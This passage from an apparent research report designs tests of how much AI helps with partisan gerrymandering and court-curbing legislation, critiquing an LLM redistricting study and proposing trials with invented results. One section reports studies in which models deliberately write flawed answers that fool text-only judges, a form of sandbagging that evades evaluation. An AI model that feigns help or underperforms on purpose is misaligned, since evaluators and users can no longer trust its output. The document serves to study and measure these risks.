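Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the main experiment and reported detailed results for seven swing states: Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. They measured "unfairness" as the share of residents whose preferred party loses in their district. In North Carolina it was 39.4% with the agents, 41.9% on ordinary ReCom maps and 41.5% on the enacted map. Unfairness was lower with the agents than with ReCom in all seven states, and lower than on the enacted map in six. Most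 runs took less than 30 seconds. Results barely changed with eight other models, including Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.

These results are weaker than they look because the unfairness score is lower for lopsided districts, where fewer people vote for a loser. In the invented state, the even split scores 40% and the 6, 6, 6, 1, 1 gerrymander scores 28%, so the gerrymander is rated fairer. A map in which every district is unanimous scores zero, the best possible score.

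The measure of partisan bias has a worse problem because it hardly responds to the map. It averages the Democratic margin over all districts, and when turnout is equal across districts, that average is the statewide margin wherever the lines are drawn. It therefore gives the same figure for all three splits of the invented state. It barely varies in Arizona either, where four standard sampling methods all score 2.68 or 2.69 (in hundredths).

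Li and colleagues also report that their results vary 100 to 1,000 times less than those of other methods, but their own figures cast doubt on this. Pennsylvania's average compactness score is 4.19 in the main results and 3.13 in a later check of ten runs, a difference more than 300 times the reported standard deviation. That deviation therefore does not capture how much the results can change when someone repeats the experiment.

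The language models did little of the work, which is the most relevant finding for measuring uplift. ReCom drew every line, and the models only chose among its maps. Li and colleagues compared the models' choices with simple rules, such as always picking the map with the greatest partisan advantage, and the models achieved lower unfairness. Li and colleagues did not report whether the models' choices won more seats for their own side, which is what an aggrandizer would want to know. An aggrandizer with a majority also faces no opponent who can freeze districts.

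The experiment hints that models may be willing to help with partisan mapmaking. The instructions told each agent to maximize its party's electoral advantage within the law and named packing and cracking among the strategies. Models from American, European and Chinese developers all played the game. They might respond differently to a real request from a legislature. Whether they should accept lawful partisan work is a separate question.

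### A test of uplift in mapmaking

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether coding agents help people draw more favourable maps. It would be fairly simple to run. Participants would receive population and voting data for a state, a list of legal rules and the same instruction to maximize one party's expected seats. Researchers would compare four arms:

- novices with free mapping software and the internet, but no AI
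- novices with the same tools and a coding agent
- experienced users of professional redistricting software
- a standard short-burst optimizer that runs without human help

The data should describe an invented state, or a real one with population data from a past decade, so that no legislature could adopt the resulting maps. An invented state would also prevent a model from copying a gerrymander it had seen in training.

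Researchers should first check that each map is lawful, because an unlawful map is useless to the client. A program can check that districts are connected, that their populations are close enough and that the map obeys any limit on splitting counties. Researchers should then calculate expected seats using an election that participants have not seen. This would expose dummymanders, which win many seats narrowly on the old votes but may lose them on the new ones. Researchers should also record the hours each participant spends and how long it takes to produce the first lawful map.

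The following results are invented. The state has 14 districts, and the median map in a neutral ensemble gives the party 6.1 seats. Unlawful maps count as 6.1 seats in the averages, meaning no gain.

| Arm | Lawful maps | Expected seats | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 70% | 6.8 | 20 |
| Novice with AI | 90% | 8.9 | 9 |
| Experienced user | 100% | 9.1 | 12 |
| Optimizer alone | 100% | 9.6 | 3 |

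The uplift for novices is 8.9 − 6.8, or 2.1 seats, plus 11 hours saved. Substitution is (8.9 − 6.8) ÷ (9.1 − 6.8), or 91%, so a novice with AI gets nearly all the improvement an experienced user would provide. Novices capture 20% of the optimizer's gain without AI and 80% with it. The optimizer may miss the best map, so a skilled participant could score above 100%.

Seat counts also carry more information than a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable on a draft bill, which keeps the trial small. With the conventions used earlier, the number of people per arm is:

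n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 seats, detecting a one-seat difference takes about 23 people per arm. Detecting the 25-point gain in the earlier drafting example took about 54 per arm. Researchers would still need to test several states, because a model might do well on one state's geography and badly on another's.

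In these invented results the optimizer beats everyone, so the AI may help mainly by getting an optimizer to work. Another arm of the study could test this by giving some novices a working optimizer and a short manual, but no AI. If they also reached 8.9 seats, the benefit of AI would be ease of use, and a well-designed free program could give anyone the same benefit.

The optimizer also solves an easier problem than a real mapmaker does. Rigamer called the arithmetic simple and dealing with politicians almost impossible, because they want one relative's street in their district and the next street out of it. In Louisiana, a map with six Republican districts would have meant cutting the Republican share of House Majority Leader Steve Scalise's safe seat from about 75% to 55%. Thomas Hofeller's clients paid him to turn such wishes into district lines. A second task could test that skill by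 giving participants a list of vague and conflicting demands from invented legislators, then changing two of the demands halfway through. Real legislators or their former staff would judge whether they could accept the resulting map. Experienced mapmakers would probably keep a larger lead on this task than on the first.

The same trial could measure how much AI helps people challenge a map. Participants would compare a finished map with a neutral ensemble and report the result, which researchers would already know. Some would also have to meet the demands of *Callais* by drawing a map, without using race, that gives the party in power as many seats as the original and treats minority voters better.

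## Whether graded drafts predict real effects

A mapmaking trial can count expected seats, which are close to what an aggrandizer wants. A grade for a draft law is much further from the law's effect. A draft can entrench someone only if it is usable, a politician adopts it, the legislature enacts it, the courts uphold it, and later governments leave it in place.

### From draft to lasting effect

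The chance of a lasting effect is the product of the chances at each step, where each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The figures in this example are invented:

| Step | Small party | Small party with AI | Governing majority | Majority with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft is usable | 20% | 45% | 95% | 98% |
| Sponsor adopts it | 50% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Legislature enacts it | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
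| Courts uphold it | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Law lasts | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| **All five steps** | **0.13%** | **0.28%** | **32.3%** | **33.3%** |

AI more than doubles the small party's share of usable drafts, but the party's chance of a lasting effect rises by only 0.16 percentage points because it almost never has the votes. Even perfect drafts would raise that chance to only 0.6%. The majority's share of usable drafts rises by only three percentage points, but its chance of a lasting effect rises by one point.

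The difference in the last row measures how much entrenchment AI causes. The ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues prefer would be misleading here. It stays at 2.25 for the small party and 1.03 for the majority along the whole chain, so it makes the small party look like the bigger concern.

The calculation assumes that AI changes only the first step. If better drafting also raised the chance of winning in court from 60% to 70%, the majority's chance of a lasting effect would be 38.9%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points. Graders should therefore score a draft's legal durability separately from its usability.

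American records give rough rates for two of the steps. Members of the US House introduce about one bill for every three that House lawyers draft, and about a fifth of the state bills copied from interest groups became law. Both figures cover mostly ordinary bills, and a determined majority would get more of its drafts introduced and passed. Some laws also have their effect without going through every step. Hungary's, for example, forced judges to retire before any court had ruled on it.

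### Expert panels

A blind panel of lawyers is the obvious way to grade a draft, but lawyers often give the same work different marks. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams in Germany. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average. If the marks follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Averaging three graders' marks would reduce the typical error to about one point, and averaging nine to about 0.6.

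Averaging experts' grades doesn't help when they disagree about grading principles. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared three examiners' marks on the same Thai bar exam essays. The official rules did not settle how to mark an essay that reached the right answer but left out the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 points out of 10 and the third gave 1 or 2, so an average of about 5 would not reflect any examiner's view.

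The examiners agreed well on questions with explicit rules. Similarly, *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) reports that two lawyers using a rubric that split each case into separate legal issues reached an agreement score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect. Detailed rubrics can therefore remove much of the disagreement, but only on questions with settled answers.

Constitutional law has many unsettled questions. Israel's Supreme Court split 8–7 over the reasonableness amendment, though all the judges read the same text and heard the same arguments. If 40% of constitutional lawyers thought a draft was sound, a random panel of three would approve it by majority about 35% of the time, so the grade would depend heavily on who served. A panel should include lawyers from different schools of thought and report how they divided.

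### Rubrics with model judges

Model judges are much cheaper than experts, and on explicit criteria they can agree with an expert about as well as another expert does. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts had a kappa of 0.589, while GPT-4.1 averaged 0.605 with the experts. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model judge agreed with legal experts on 79% of individual criteria.

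Agreement of 79% between the judge and an expert is good enough to compare averages over many drafts, but it is a shaky basis for an all-pass rate. On a rubric with 56 criteria, the median in the Legal Agent Benchmark, the two would disagree on about 12, which is more than the roughly seven that Claude Opus 4.8 missed on a typical task it failed.

Reliability also depends on the task. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), where every question about a statute had an official answer, the model judge had 88% agreement with human graders, and most of its errors came from being too strict. Open-ended legal writing is harder to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a model's grades for a Polish appeal board's qualifying exam differed substantially from the human examiners' grades.

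Pooling several judges' grades reduces some errors. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, cites a study in which pooling three models' grades improved agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

But a larger panel still leaves out any view that none of its models reflects. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the disputed Thai essays to 26 models, and none consistently marked them the way the strict examiner did. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with 15 US Supreme Court justices on 1,749 cases and similarly found that the models' positions clustered more tightly than the justices' did. The main weakness of model graders for court-curbing laws is that they may leave out the view held by the judges who decide the case.

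### Review by opposing lawyers

Researchers could also give lawyers a fixed number of hours to find grounds for challenging each draft, without telling them whether the drafters had used AI. Former judges would then decide which objections were sound. This test is closer than rubric grading to what happens to a real law, and it can expose omissions that the rubric's writers never considered.

Lawyers may be well suited to this work. In the forecasting study by Ruger and colleagues, legal experts were less accurate than a statistical model overall, but they did comparatively better in cases about judicial power.

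The main drawback is that the score depends on who attacks the draft. Guha, Zhang and colleagues point out in *There is no free benchmark* that even a brief's persuasiveness may depend on the opponent and the judge. A weak team would make every draft look safe. Researchers can measure a team's skill by planting known flaws in some drafts. If the team finds 60% of the planted flaws and three that were already in the draft, the draft probably had about five to begin with.

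### Scoring against past outcomes

Real rulings make it possible to check predictions without relying on graders' opinions. But good legal reasoning doesn't guarantee correct predictions. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights, asking it to analyse each case and predict the ruling. When the model was given an expert's step-by-step method, law students rated its reasoning as more thorough, at 4.45 out of 5 instead of 3.95. However, its accuracy fell from 82% to 77%, which is what it would have scored by predicting a violation every time.

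The comparison covers only 22 cases, and the fall in accuracy amounts to one case. The result is still a reason not to use a grade for reasoning to estimate a law's chances in court.

The main problem with past cases is that their results may be in a model's training data. Raina and colleagues used recent rulings because they noticed in early experiments that models had memorized cases, especially famous ones. The text of a case can also reveal its outcome. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found clues to the result in published decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal.

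Memory may matter less in ordinary cases. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) compared models' accuracy on decisions from 2025 onwards with their accuracy on those from 2023 or earlier. Every model scored 0.3 to 3.0 points lower on the recent decisions, but the pattern did not suggest memorization. Laws that weaken courts are more like the famous cases, because newspapers and law journals discuss them for years.

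Models are getting better at predicting court decisions. Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, trained a model on fifteen years of US Supreme Court material that correctly predicted 82% of outcomes in the term that began in October 2024. Stiglitz writes that human crowds had consistently beaten algorithms before then. The model learns the preferences of sitting justices, so it would be of little use for a newly packed court.

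### Answers that are weak on purpose

All four methods assume the model is trying to do the job. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) shows that this assumption can fail. The experimenters gave more than 80 models harmful requests and three options: refuse, help, or pretend to help with a deliberately flawed answer. Many models often pretended. Others, such as GPT-5 and Kimi K2, almost never did, and the experimenters found no clear reason for the difference.

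In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write answers that looked harmful but would not work. These answers fooled every judge the researchers tried that looked only at the text, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones.

This can bias a test in two directions. In a hypothetical test, a model receives 100 requests for court bills. It refuses 20, writes deliberately flawed bills for 30 and makes a real attempt at the other 50. Experts would accept 60% of the real attempts and none of the flawed bills.

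- A test of willingness would report that the model helped with 80% of requests, although only 50% got a real attempt.
- Experts grading the 80 bills would accept 30, or 37.5%, and might conclude that the model is a poor drafter. Its real ability is 60%.
- A model judge that missed the flaws could rate all 80 bills as highly as the real attempts.

The 37.5% figure describes what a user of that model would get from the bills it writes, but 60% is closer to what a government could get from a version without safeguards. A small office that can't spot the flaws might even do worse with the model than without it, which would be negative uplift.

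We don't know how often this happens with political requests. The experiments either gave models the option to pretend or told them to pretend, and used only English. The requests in the main experiments were also clearly harmful, while most requests for a court bill would look ordinary.

The matched pairs suggested earlier for testing refusals could also reveal this problem if experts graded the quality of both drafts. The 2025 experiments used a similar method with school mathematics. Models told to deceive got problems wrong when the wording was harmful, although they could solve harmless versions. If a model's bills get lower grades only when the purpose is harmful, the model is probably holding back.

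Another option is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. On three open-weight models, probes flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of ordinary ones. But outsiders can't use probes on a closed model without its developer's cooperation.

### Who should build and pay for the tests

In a July 2026 article in PNAS, Guha and colleagues argue that nobody in the legal AI market has the resources, expertise and incentives to run trustworthy public benchmarks alone. Legal AI companies have money and technical skill, but they can choose tasks that make their products look good. In one academic study, a Thomson Reuters research tool hallucinated on 33% of queries. The company replied that its own tests showed an error rate of about 10%, but nobody could explain the difference without details of those tests.

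Law firms know how lawyers use these tools but have a reason not to tell competitors what they learn. Academics are more independent, but they lack money and access, and journals usually expect them to publish their test data. Government bodies have a public mandate but often lack technical staff.

Guha and colleagues therefore propose a different approach for each size of budget. With a large budget, an independent body could run regular tests on private data, as the US standards agency NIST has done for facial recognition since 1994. With about a tenth of that budget, a consortium could divide the work between public bodies, academics, law firms and developers. With about a hundredth, funders should give small grants for specific questions, starting with questions about tools for people who can't afford a lawyer.

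Tests of entrenchment would be harder to fund. Law firms have no commercial reason to pay for them, and a government agency might answer to the politicians whose methods it is studying. A foundation or a consortium from several countries would be a safer funder than any single government.

If three lawyers each spent two hours on each of 100 drafts at $400 an hour, grading alone would cost $240,000. Guha and colleagues assume that legal benchmarks need such manual grading. Results from *PRBench* and *LexRubric* suggest that model judges could now do much of this grading where criteria are explicit, while lawyers check a sample and grade the disputed questions.

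A single round of testing would also go out of date. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that models' political answers can change without notice and that nobody can recover the old answers later. Their weekly monitoring found that GPT-5 refused questions about abortion more often while Texas legislators debated an abortion bill, then returned to normal a week later, though they accept that this does not establish a cause. A benchmark of political drafting would need funding for repeated tests, and every answer would have to be saved.

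### When both sides have AI

Courts, journalists and opposition lawyers can use the same models that an aggrandizer uses. Net uplift is the change in a measure's chance of success when both sides have AI, compared with when neither does.

A simple model shows how different this can be from ordinary uplift. Suppose a law survives only if its opponents miss every serious flaw. Drafters leave five flaws without AI and two with it. Opponents have a 30% chance of finding each flaw without AI and a 50% chance with it. If the searches are independent, the law's chance of survival is:

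| | Opponents without AI | Opponents with AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafters without AI** | 0.7⁵ = 17% | 0.5⁵ = 3% |
| **Drafters with AI** | 0.7² = 49% | 0.5² = 25% |

A trial that gave AI only to the drafters would measure an uplift of 32 points, but the net uplift is about 8 points when their opponents have AI too. If AI raised the opponents' chance of finding each flaw to 60%, survival would fall to 16% and the net uplift would be slightly negative, so an aggrandizer could be worse off than if neither side had AI.

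Which side gains in practice depends on several inequalities:

- **Initiative.** The drafters choose the subject and the moment, and their opponents can start only when they see the text. However, the opponents need to find just one serious flaw, while the drafters have to avoid them all.
- **Time.** If a bill passes in three days, opponents may have no time to read it without AI. They could gain more than the drafters, who may have prepared for months.
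- **Access.** A government may have unpublished data and a model without safeguards. Its opponents may have only a public chatbot that refuses some political questions.
- **Money.** Models are cheap to run, but lawyers who check the output are not. Richer organisations may also know more about which tools work. Guha and colleagues warn that law firms and public interest groups could end up in separate "rich" and "poor" testing consortia.

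Finding flaws in a law does little to help its opponents if the court is captured. AI would then help them mainly by explaining the law to voters and foreign institutions.

A trial could measure net uplift by reproducing the four cells of the table. Some teams would draft a reform for an invented country, and others would challenge it. Researchers would randomly decide which teams had AI, and former judges would rule on each challenge without knowing which teams had used AI. Researchers could then vary one inequality at a time, for example by giving opponents two days in some rounds and thirty in others. The test on past laws described earlier is safer because nobody writes a new court-curbing law, but it covers only the challengers' side, so it can't measure net uplift.

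### What to publish

Outsiders can check a test properly only if they can see its tasks and grading. But as Guha and colleagues note, once developers can train on a test, a high score may reflect memorization. Replacing the tasks every time would be expensive.

The best drafts from an entrenchment test, collected with experts' corrections, would be a useful manual for anyone trying to entrench themselves in power. The tasks are usually less sensitive. Lists of a draft's weaknesses fall in between, because they help people challenge a law but also help its drafters fix it.

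| Test material | Risk that models know it | Can outsiders check it? | Value as guidance | Link to real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed set | Low, unless it leaks | Only approved auditors | Low while closed | Depends on the tasks |
| Past cases | High for famous ones | Yes | Low, since the laws are public | Strong |
| Fictional countries | Low until published | Yes, if published | High for finished drafts | None |

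Closed task sets aren't perfectly secure. Researchers who test a commercial model have to send the tasks to its developer's servers, so they need the developer to agree not to keep the tasks or train on them.

Setting the tasks in fictional countries avoids questions with well-known answers, but someone has to write a constitution, existing statutes and enough court rulings for experts to apply. If those materials lack detail, graders will fill the gaps with assumptions from their own legal systems and disagree more. A good draft for a fictional country could also be easy to adapt to a real one.

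Past cases are the best material for forecasting and for finding flaws, because they have real outcomes and publishing them adds little danger. A closed set of fictional countries is better for drafting. Researchers could include some unpublished forecasting tasks of similar difficulty to estimate how much a model's score depends on remembering the public cases. If a model scored 70% on the public cases and 58% on the unpublished ones, up to 12 points might come from memory, though the public cases might just be easier.

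Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a compromise for study plans. National AI safety institutes would register the plans in a restricted archive and have independent experts review the methods before data collection. The same arrangement could work for drafts and detailed rubrics. The scores, the grading method, the graders' agreement and a few sample tasks would be public. Reviewers should come from more than one country, so that no government controls access to tests of its own methods.
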